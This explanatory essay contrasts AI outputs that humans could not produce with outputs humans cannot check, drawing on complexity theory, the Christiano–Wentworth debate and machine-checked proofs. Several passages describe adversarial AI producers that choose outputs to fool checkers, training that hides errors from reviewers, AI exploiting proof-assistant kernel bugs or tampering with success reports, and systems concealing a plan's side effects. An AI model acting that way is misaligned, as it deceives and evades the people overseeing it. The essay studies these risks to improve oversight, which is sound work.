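# AI outputs that humans could not produce and AI outputs that humans cannot evaluate

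## Producing an answer and judging an answer

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can surpass people by producing something that no person could have produced, or something that no person can judge. Simple cases show that one can happen without the other, though people who write about the future of AI often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose an AI system writes a formal proof of a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. No mathematician could have found the proof, but anyone with a computer can check that its steps are valid by using a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Now suppose the system writes a plan for a country's schools, pensions and power supply over the next hundred years. Ministers can read the whole plan but have no way of telling whether it is better than another, and none of them will live to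 see how it turns out.

The proof *exceeds human generation* because no person or team could have produced it with the time and means available. The plan *exceeds human evaluation* because people, with the tools and time available, cannot tell a good output of this kind from a bad one reliably enough for its use. Evaluation, or checking, is any way of finding out whether an output is good enough to use, including inspection, proof, test and experiment. Verification is narrower and means checking an output against a criterion stated in advance, as a proof assistant does.

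"Means available" has to exclude the AI system itself, since people who have the system can produce any of its outputs by asking for it. The ability to evaluate applies to a kind of output rather than a single output, because one correct verdict is weak evidence that a reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones. A reviewer who approves everything is right about every good output, so the ability to check shows only when some of the outputs are bad.

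### Why the difference matters

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned when it pursues something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a misaligned system as one that produces its outputs for reasons that people would not endorse. Much of the hope and fear about AI concerns transformative work, meaning work that, if AI completed it, would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution or end the danger from unsafe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the second kind in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He uses "pivotal act" to mean a single act that greatly improves humanity's prospects, such as preventing anyone from building unsafe AI. (His stock example, which he does not recommend, is destroying every GPU, the type of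 chip on which developers train AI.) He argues that an AI system useful enough for this must give outputs that people cannot check, so they would have to trust it blindly. This argument infers that people cannot judge a plan from the fact that they could not have devised it. The formal proof shows that this inference does not always hold, so anyone who makes it needs to explain why it holds for the output in question.

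### Four combinations

| | People can check it | People cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can produce it** | A completed sudoku grid | An essay that may copy an unknown source |
| **People cannot produce it** | A formal proof that no team could have found in the time | A hundred-year national plan that relies on facts unknown to people |

The example at the bottom right has to specify a plan that works because of something nobody knows, since a ministry can write a hundred-year plan in a month. This qualifier makes it hard to show that any actual output belongs there, because people who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one cannot tell whether the AI system's plan is better than their own.

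The top right cell gets the least attention. Anyone can write an essay that copies from somewhere, but checking whether an essay is copied requires an open-ended search. Finding the source proves the copying, but failing to find one proves very little, because the reader may not have looked hard enough. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the same reason why it is hard to show that a mathematical problem has no solution.

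Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had experts search for plagiarism in AI-written research. They gave 13 experts 50 documents, 36 of them new proposals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), and asked them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. When an expert reported a close match, Gupta and Pruthi contacted the earlier paper's authors. They confirmed 12 of the 50 documents (24%) as direct copies or heavy borrowings. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where they could not reach the authors. The software that generated the new proposals had its own plagiarism filter, but the filter rejects only about 1% of proposals. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who had no reason to suspect copying rated proposals from the same method as more novel than human ones. Two of the four examples published from that study turned out to be among the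 copies. The search was feasible, but only for specialists who knew what to look for. Gupta and Pruthi think even these specialists probably missed some copies, since they had limited time.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that there is no reliable way to tell afterwards whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It also reports that widely used detectors classified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-written.

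Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives a purer case. An overseer wants a random string of bits. The producer could toss a coin, or it could feed some input to a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The overseer sees only the string and cannot tell which method the producer used. So people can be unable to evaluate an output even when they are more intelligent than the AI that produced it.

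### What "can check" depends on

Whether people can check an output depends on who they are, what tools and how much time they have, which property they are judging, whether they check before or after the output is used, what error rate is acceptable, and whether the producer is honest or adversarial (trying to get bad outputs accepted). Changing one of these conditions can reverse the answer.

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. That is true of whether the site works, but checking whether it leaks private messages takes security specialists, and they may miss the flaw too.

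Tools can shift the balance a long way. With an answer key anyone can mark a competition problem in mathematics, and with a thorough set of test cases nobody has to read a program line by line; these are Wei's examples, and in both of them somebody has done the hard part beforehand. An AI system can also serve as the tool. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if a second model points out a possible bug to him, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. (This helps with the bugs that the second model points out.)

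Judging an answer can take as long as producing it, or longer. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. An editor who could check an essay in a week may therefore be unable to check it in ten minutes.

Some outputs are nearly impossible to judge before use but easy to judge afterwards. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, another of Wei's examples, but learning whether it benefits a population would take years. Research ideas are similar. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research, cites a finding that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do once carried out. Waiting for the result works well when a bad result does little harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives thalidomide as a case where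 the harm was great, because chemists could synthesise the drug before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

What counts as "reliably enough for its use" depends on how many faults that use can tolerate. A reviewer who misses one fault in twenty may be good enough for a draft that colleagues will read again, but not nearly good enough for a reactor's control software. People are also poor judges of their own error rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct outputs, visible failures or silent defects, while researchers recorded their actions, gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or misread evidence of it that they had already seen. A reviewer's confidence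 is therefore weak evidence of their ability to judge outputs, and measuring that ability requires outputs with faults the experimenter already knows about.

The producer's intentions matter because the producer chooses what to submit. Anyone can write a program that halts, as *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. A cooperative programmer will stick to programs that clearly halt, while a hostile one can choose programs for which this is unclear. Training can create a similar problem without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses AI agents doing alignment research, warns that optimisation against human reviewers concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Training that rewards whatever passes review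 removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An error rate from ordinary human work would then be too optimistic for the AI system's work, even with the same reviewers.

### Had not, could not, could never

"No person could have produced it" can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength: that nobody had produced it, that nobody could have done so in the time available, or, most strongly, that nobody ever could. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-written proof on a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents worked at once and reached a solution after 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account as reported in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026). No team of mathematicians could plausibly have matched that pace. But human mathematicians were already closing in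 on a solution, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), which counts heavily against the claim that nobody ever could have produced one.

It can be hard to establish even that humans had not already produced a result. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that nobody outside a company can tell whether its language model's result is new or reworded from training data that the company keeps closed. A search may miss an earlier version because it is in another language or formulated differently. Showing that humans could not have produced the result requires a comparison with what the same researchers would have achieved with the same resources and no AI. Mossel asks for this comparison and notes that reports of discoveries do not supply it. One of his cases is AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind system that reportedly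 discovered superhuman algorithms for multiplying matrices. According to Mossel, Kauers and Moosbauer later showed that standard combinatorial search could find some of them.

When people can check an output exactly, there is reason to doubt that they could never have produced it, because they could propose candidates one after another and test each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between producing and checking lies in the amount of search required. For formal proofs, people could list every string of symbols in order of length and run each through the proof assistant. If a theorem has a formal proof, this procedure will eventually find one. The search is wildly impractical, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives $50^{1000} \approx 10^{1699}$ strings of 1,000 characters, and serious proofs are much longer. So the claim that people could never have produced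 an output they can check exactly is a claim about the time and means available to them, which is why the definition refers to both. Without an exact check the procedure fails, because people might write down a brilliant hundred-year plan by luck and have no way of recognising it.

### Checking, understanding and trusting

People can check an output without understanding it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare's prose, whose brilliance people can recognise without being able to explain it, let alone reproduce it. Mathematicians told NPR that they believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have so far learned very little from it. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI uses the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw its design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits laws of physics that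 they did not know. They could still switch on a finished machine and feel the cold air, but they could not predict the cold from the design or know to look for leaking refrigerant. Understanding helps most with properties like this, which nobody thought to test.

How much users need to understand is disputed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that they can use an AI agent safely without knowing how it works, as long as they can verify what it produced. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. The two positions are compatible because the second is about who answers for an output, not whether it is correct.

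People do not need to trust the producer of an answer if they have a good way to check the answer itself. They can accept a valid proof even from a misaligned AI system. Cook describes certificates, short pieces of extra data that show that a large number is prime or that a solution to certain optimisation problems is the best possible. Even if a powerful computer found the solution, a phone can verify it, and nobody has to know anything about the powerful computer. Where no check is available, people have to rely on evidence about the producer, such as its track record or what researchers can observe of its internal processing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests asking an AI system for the main side effects of its own plan. If the system decided to hide them, an overseer who could inspect its reasoning would in principle see that decision. The paper acknowledges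 that this would not reveal side effects the system is unaware of. An honest system could therefore still propose a disastrous plan.

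## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is easy enough

People who expect to rely on AI for difficult work often argue that checking an output is easier than producing it. This comparative claim does not establish the absolute claim that anyone who wants to use the output needs, which is that checking is reliable and easy enough for the use in question. Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard for the people who have to do it.

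Much of the support for the comparative claim comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much work computers need to solve problems. Its most famous question, whether P equals NP, is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most specialists think the answer is no.

### P and NP

Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a given number is a perfect square, and measure how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the length of the input. P is the class of questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of length $n$ stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps does not run in polynomial time. For an input of length 100, $n^2$ is 10,000, while $2^n$ is about $1.3 \times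 10^{30}$, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second 40 trillion years.

NP is the class of questions for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) The computer scientist Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the definition as follows, where $L$ is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes:

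$$w \in L \iff \exists y\,\big(|y| \le |w|^k \text{ and } R(w,y)\big)$$

The answer for the input $w$ is yes exactly when some text $y$, no longer than a fixed power of the length of $w$, passes the test $R$. The test must run in polynomial time. Theorists call $y$ a certificate.

For example, take four statements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and ask whether some choice of true or false for each makes this formula true: (*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or *d*) and (not *a* or not *c* or not *d*). One certificate is "*a* and *b* true, *c* and *d* false", and you check it by finding one true item in each bracket. Four statements allow only 16 choices, so finding a certificate is easy too. But 300 statements allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ choices, and checking one of them still means reading the formula once. Theorists call this problem 3-SAT because each bracket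 has three items.

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can answer the question quickly can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Nobody has proved whether NP contains anything more. If P equals NP, computers can find certificates in polynomial time as well as check them. For 3-SAT, the computer would test whether the formula can still come out true with *a* set to true. If so, it keeps that setting, and if not, it sets *a* to false. It then does the same for *b* and each remaining statement. After 300 tests, it has a complete certificate for 300 statements.

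3-SAT is one of many hundreds of NP-complete problems, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook notes that industry would profit from such an algorithm, and that a vast number of programmers and engineers have looked for one over decades and failed. He gives this failure as one of the better reasons for believing that P and NP differ.

The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described what would be at risk if AI solved it. But AI had already changed what theorists believe about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. They had widely accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó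 la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced an AI-written refutation, an algorithm that is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. Outside experts had yet to review it. The proof assistant Lean had confirmed a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) said that the refutation had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

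A proof that P and NP differ would support the claim that checking is easier than producing less than people tend to assume. It would show that some problems in NP have no algorithm that is fast on every input. Stephen Cook points out that there could still be algorithms that are fast on most inputs, in which case finding an answer would usually be easy. "Polynomial" is also a rough stand-in for "fast", since an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is useless even for an input of length 10.

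Factoring is the usual example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to produce. As John D. Cook explains, recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this. Here too, though, nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports rumours in November 2026 that AI companies had found a fast method, but adds that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, the widely used encryption system that depends on factoring.

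### The travelling salesman

A salesman wants to visit 20 cities once each and return home by the shortest route. Since the trip is a loop, it does not matter where he starts. The other 19 cities can follow in 19! orders, and halving this number removes the trips that run the same loop backwards:

$$\frac{19!}{2} \approx 6.1 \times 10^{16}$$

A computer that measured a billion trips a second would need almost two years to measure every possible round trip through 20 cities, and about 140 trillion years for 30 cities.

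How hard an answer is to check depends on what is claimed about it. Suppose someone hands the salesman a trip through 20 cities and says that it is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. He can check this in a few minutes by making sure that every city appears once and adding up the 20 distances. If they say instead that it is the shortest trip possible, one shorter trip would refute the claim, but confirming it means ruling out every other trip, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every set of cities.

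*NPC Pill #2* (2014) states both versions of the problem. Deciding whether any trip is within a given length is NP-complete. Deciding whether a given trip is the shortest is coNP-complete, so it is among the hardest questions in coNP, the class in which every *no* answer has a short certificate (here, a shorter trip). Theorists expect, but have not proved, that some *yes* answers to these hardest questions have no short certificate.

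Listing every trip is a very slow way to find the shortest one. A method from the 1960s works through sets of cities of increasing size, keeping only the shortest route for each set and each possible last city. For $n$ cities it takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps. That is about 420 million steps for 20 cities, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds, but about $10^{34}$ for 100 cities. No known method is fast on all inputs.

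Other methods do much better on particular maps. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) solved the largest problem in a standard collection. A program that looks for good trips without guaranteeing the best had found one of length 142,382,641. Proving that no trip was shorter took over 136 years of processor time. The proof divides all possible trips into groups and gives each group a lower bound, meaning that no trip in the group is shorter than that length. Every bound was above 142,382,640, and the distances are whole numbers, so no trip can be shorter than the one the program found.

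Applegate and colleagues stored the groups and bounds in a 32-megabyte file and wrote a separate program to check it. The check took about 569 hours, or more than three weeks, on one processor. That was roughly a two-thousandth of the time the original computation used, though the machines may have differed in speed. So checking a proof that a trip is the shortest can take far less time than finding the proof, but still much longer than adding up the trip's 85,900 distances, which a computer can do in well under a second.

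People who rely on such a proof have to trust the program that checks it. In 1954 Dantzig and colleagues solved a problem with 49 American cities and gave a proof short enough to check by hand. A tour of Sweden took 84.8 years of processor time to verify, and the University of Waterloo's *Moats* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever be able to give a proof for that tour that can be checked by hand.

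### The halting objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to drawing general conclusions from examples like these. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. People who get their intuitions from NP have therefore learned that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which is not saying much. (Even this is too generous, because NP includes all of P, where producing an answer can be as quick as checking it.)

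His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, however fast the computer. Suppose a program H could decide this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that D halts and halting if H predicts that D loops. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. People can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but while it is still running they may be unable to tell whether it will ever stop.

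Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this only makes borderline cases hard. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he needs very precise instruments and a clearer idea of what "tall" means to check it. But he can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if someone submits an unclear program, such as one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only when it finds one, the customer can reject it and ask for another.

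This works as long as the checker notices which cases are unclear. Wentworth answered that an adversarial producer would look for outputs that fool the checker, and a fooled checker does not ask again. Christiano thought that someone else could then point out the trick, and that a real flaw is usually easy to confirm once pointed out. He had looked at some results of a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when someone explained them. Wentworth was not persuaded, because people who cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw would rarely notice an example of it, and their not having seen any is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

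Wentworth is right about flaws that nobody can ever recognise, but Christiano answered that flaws vary in how hard they are to recognise. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software they can settle a dispute over a flaw by carrying out the attack. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, researchers would expect to find many that take a hundred hours.

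Another commenter asked whether the halting example compares the right things. A customer has to judge just the program they receive, so the example matters only if some particular halting program is easier to write than to confirm. Cryptography can supply one, using a function that stretches a short secret into a much longer string that looks random. This assumes, as cryptographers generally do, that such functions exist. The producer picks a secret, computes the string, and writes a program that tries every secret in turn, stops if one of them gives the string, and otherwise loops forever. The producer picked a secret that gives the string, so they know the program halts. A customer who sees only the program would have to search through the secrets, and if each is 256 bits long there are about $10^{77}$ of them. If the producer also hands over the secret, the customer can check it instantly.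 A customer can therefore insist on evidence along with the program, which gives some support to Christiano's advice to send unclear cases back.

A different commenter defended the comparative claim by pointing out that P and NP are classes of questions, and that people can choose what counts as a proof. For a fixed question, such as whether a particular program halts, checking can never be harder than producing if any valid proof system is allowed. If an algorithm can find a proof whenever one exists, the checker can accept a blank page as the "proof" and run the algorithm. The same argument shows that P is contained in NP.

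The argument is correct, but it guarantees very little. Checking takes no more effort than producing, but when an output exceeds human generation, producing it by definition takes more effort than people can manage. The argument also applies only to answers to a fixed question, whereas someone who orders a program wants an object with a certain property and leaves the choice of object to the producer. The commenter also raises a more useful possibility: for some questions, people can feasibly check a proof that nobody could feasibly find. Whether NP contains such questions is the P versus NP problem again.

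### Experience in research and engineering

Christiano bases his case more on experience in research and development than on complexity theory. He disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that people could not check the work of an AI system capable of a pivotal act, because he thinks checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. Asked for examples from different fields, he gave a list but said he had worked in only a few of those fields.

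He said that recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and that a mediocre researcher can spot an important new idea that they could not have come up with. Checking that software is good is easier than writing it, and testing whether a GPU or a quantum computer works is much easier than building one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented either theory. He thinks the same is true of philosophy, forecasting and ideas about alignment, though he grants that the evidence there is less objective.

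Christiano attaches conditions to several of these examples. Readers of a machine learning paper may need independent replications or access to the code. Software reviewers should be able to run the program, and its author should explain it clearly and write good tests. The case for hardware is clearest when people can run experiments on it, and Christiano is less sure about judging a design and manufacturing process. In most of his examples, people check with the help of tests, data or explanations, so his list is weaker evidence about outputs that have none of these.

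Wentworth replied that in most fields expertise is about as hard to recognise as to acquire, because the hard part is knowing what to ask and pay attention to. Someone responded that a person with no hacking skills can still see whether a hack works. Wentworth answered that good code also has to be easy to understand and change later, and a non-expert will not think to ask about that. He added that fields like this are hard for outsiders to understand, so clear examples are rare. This would explain why the examples that come to mind tend to favour Christiano, but it also makes Wentworth's claim hard to test.

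Checking can also fail for a long time in a field with very high standards. One commenter brought up Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Checking Kempe's argument was surely easier than devising it, but everyone who used the proof during those years was relying on a mistake.

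Part of the disagreement is about how much reliability people need. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that under the same rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He agreed that investigators do not catch all fraud, but thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching it. That may be enough for someone who can dismiss a dishonest contractor and repair the damage, but not if a single undetected fault would be catastrophic.

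### Easier is not the same as easy enough

Another participant accepted that checking is much easier than producing but denied that it is generally easy enough. John D. Cook is more hopeful, writing that an unreliable AI system is acceptable if its solutions are far easier to verify than to generate. Some arithmetic shows that other conditions must also hold.

Let $g$ be the share of proposals that are good, $a$ the share of good proposals that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of bad proposals that the checker accepts. Then

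$$\text{share of accepted proposals that are good} = \frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)b}$$

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, 5% of them good, and the checker accepts 90% of the good ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good then depends on how many bad ones the checker accepts.

| Share of bad proposals that the checker accepts | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
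|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 50% | 45 | 475 | 9% |

If there are 19 bad proposals for every good one, a checker who accepts only one bad proposal in ten will still find that about two thirds of the proposals they approve are bad.

Now suppose that a person needs a year to produce one good proposal. Checking a proposal takes an afternoon if letting through half of the bad ones is acceptable, a week if the limit is 10%, and a month if it is 1%. Checking is easier than producing in all three cases, so the comparative claim holds. Whether the absolute claim holds depends on what the proposals are for. The afternoon check barely helps, since 9% of the proposals it approves are good, compared with 5% of all proposals. With the week-long check, 32% of approved proposals are good. That is more than six times better than picking at random, and would be useful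 to a chemist choosing compounds for a cheap laboratory test. The month-long check raises the share to 83%, which is still far too low for a reactor's control software, because about one approved program in six would be bad.

The absolute claim can also fail because checking takes too long. Spending a month on each of the 1,000 proposals takes 1,000 months and yields 45 good ones. That is about 22 months of checking for each good proposal, when producing one by hand would have taken 12. With these figures, sorting through the AI system's output saves work only if checking a proposal is at least 22 times faster than producing a good one. If people could not have produced a good proposal at all, the 22 months may still be worth spending.

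Rejecting proposals and asking again does not raise the percentages in the table. If every new proposal has the same 5% chance of being good, a customer with the 10% checker who keeps asking until something passes will go through about seven proposals on average, and the one that passes will have only a 32% chance of being good. Asking again helps when the checker rarely accepts a bad proposal, as with Christiano's pile of sand.

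Repeated checks can help more. If a second checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes reviews whatever the first one accepted, the share of accepted proposals that are good rises from 32% to 81%. A third checker raises it to 97%, but the three together reject 27% of the good proposals. If all the checkers miss the same faults, the second and third catch no additional bad proposals.

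A better producer also raises the share of approved proposals that are good. If half of the proposals were good instead of 5%, 90% of those the 10% checker approved would be good, even though its checking had not improved. A good record among approved outputs may therefore reflect the producer's ability more than the checker's. All these figures assume that $b$ stays the same, but an adversarial producer would try to raise it.

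### When nobody can state the criterion

Measuring any of these error rates requires someone who can tell which proposals were good. In the travelling salesman problem, the standard is clear even when no one can find the answer, because "shortest" has an exact meaning. Another participant in these debates contrasted problems like this with choosing a refrigerator.

The participant's mathematical example was counting how many combinations of true-or-false choices satisfy a formula such as the one in 3-SAT. Theorists believe that answers to this problem are hard to check, but trying every combination and counting the successes would work given enough time. Someone who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values also cannot easily check a recommendation, but nobody can describe even a slow procedure for finding the answer. If they could write down a scoring formula that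 was quick to compute, the problem would be easy, because a computer could score every refrigerator the shop sells. Asking whether the problem belongs to P or NP does not help, because they don't have that formula.

Stephen Cook makes the same point by asking what a practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would make possible. Computers could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, because they can already recognise a formal proof. Before they could find proofs that people understand, someone would have to write an algorithm that recognises such proofs. He says much the same about designing aeroplane wings, creating physical theories and composing music, where success would depend on how far people could find an efficient way to recognise a good result.

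People often recognise what they want when they see it, even if they could not define it beforehand, but this can fail. One commenter imagined a customer who can give a programmer only a vague description of the app they want. After a lot of discussion, the customer can tell that the proposed app is not what they wanted, but may still be unable to say what would be. Someone who buys a refrigerator is a little better off, since after a year they will know whether it is noisy and whether the shelves are the right height. They still will not know whether another one would have suited them better.

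## Proofs that no human found and a machine can check

The rules for a correct formal proof are exact, so a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. In 2026, AI systems began to produce such proofs for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

A result like this is right if each step follows from earlier ones and the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant. Mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true and whether it matters. A proof assistant checks only the steps, so people have to judge the rest.

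### How a proof assistant works

To prove a theorem in Lean, the author states it in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof in which every step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule lets the author conclude B after proving both A and "if A then B". A small program called the kernel enforces these rules. Larger programs help authors search for proofs and fill in routine steps. These programs don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks every proof they help produce. The same is true of an AI system that writes proofs, even a dishonest one.

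Length matters much less than it does for human readers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with the company's AI model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that a careful reader would overlook. The chance that the whole proof contained no such error would be

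$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{17{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-17} \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 24 million. A kernel's mistakes do not pile up like this. If its programmers implemented the rules correctly, the last line is as safe as the first.

Authors can still cheat by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof or by adding axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who adds 0 = 1 as an axiom can prove anything. Lean can list every axiom and "sorry" that a proof relies on, so a reader can rule out both tricks in seconds.

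Bugs in the kernel are harder to rule out. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau and colleagues (2020) reported that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, another proof assistant. People trying to write a real proof are unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might well find one, since exploiting a bug that makes every statement provable is much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean file can also run its own code while it compiles, so a hostile author could try to tamper with the program that reports success.

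The usual defence is to export the finished proof and run it through several independently written checkers. Members of the Lean community did this for the Riemann proof within a day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs. Those bugs would also have to let through the same false step, which is even less likely to happen by accident. Checkers built from the same design give less protection because they may share a bug.

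### Checking by reading

Before proof assistants, a proof counted as correct when enough experts had read it and found nothing wrong. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem passed this test in 1879. Kempe removed one country from the map, coloured the others, and put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected countries. A country with five neighbours sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap worked on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map on which doing both gave two neighbouring countries the same colour. A proof assistant would have rejected this step, because no rule leads from "each swap works" to "both swaps work together". The theorem was true, and Georges Gonthier completed a proof of it in the proof assistant Coq in 2005.

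In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, which tends to expose errors. De Millo and colleagues objected to formal proofs that computer programs are correct because they thought these proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so there would be no social process and no good reason to believe the proofs.

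The Riemann proof is a counterexample to the last step. Nobody has read all 17 million lines, yet mathematicians have good reason to believe the proof. The social process remains, however. People trust Lean partly because many mathematicians have used it for years, and somebody still has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted. Somebody also still has to explain and simplify the proof, and De Millo and colleagues were right that mathematicians get much of a proof's value from this work.

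### The Navier–Stokes theorem

OpenAI's proof of September 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (how thick it is), and $f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid's volume stays constant.

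In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no sudden jumps or kinks, must stay smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The institute's official statement lists four versions of the problem, and solving any one of them would win the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that flows with no outside force stay smooth forever. Versions C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down, which may include a smooth outside force.

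OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. Its theorem, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates it, is that for every viscosity, some smooth force acting only in a limited region and for a limited time drives a fluid from rest to blowup at time 1. The fluid's energy stays finite throughout.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Without that condition, you could pick any volume-preserving flow that blows up and define $f$ as whatever makes the first equation true. The force would normally blow up too, so this would prove nothing interesting. In OpenAI's example, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches out while its core shrinks and speeds up. The energy can stay finite because it depends on the volume of the moving fluid as well as its speed. If the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the energy halves. The terms of the equation become enormous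 but almost cancel, leaving a smooth force.

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains the first stage of the construction, a vortex that nearly satisfies the equations. Part of the error shrinks faster than any power of the time left before the blowup, so it can go into the smooth force. The rest need not be small. The second stage, the subject of *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), cancels it by adding rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow.

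### How OpenAI found the proof

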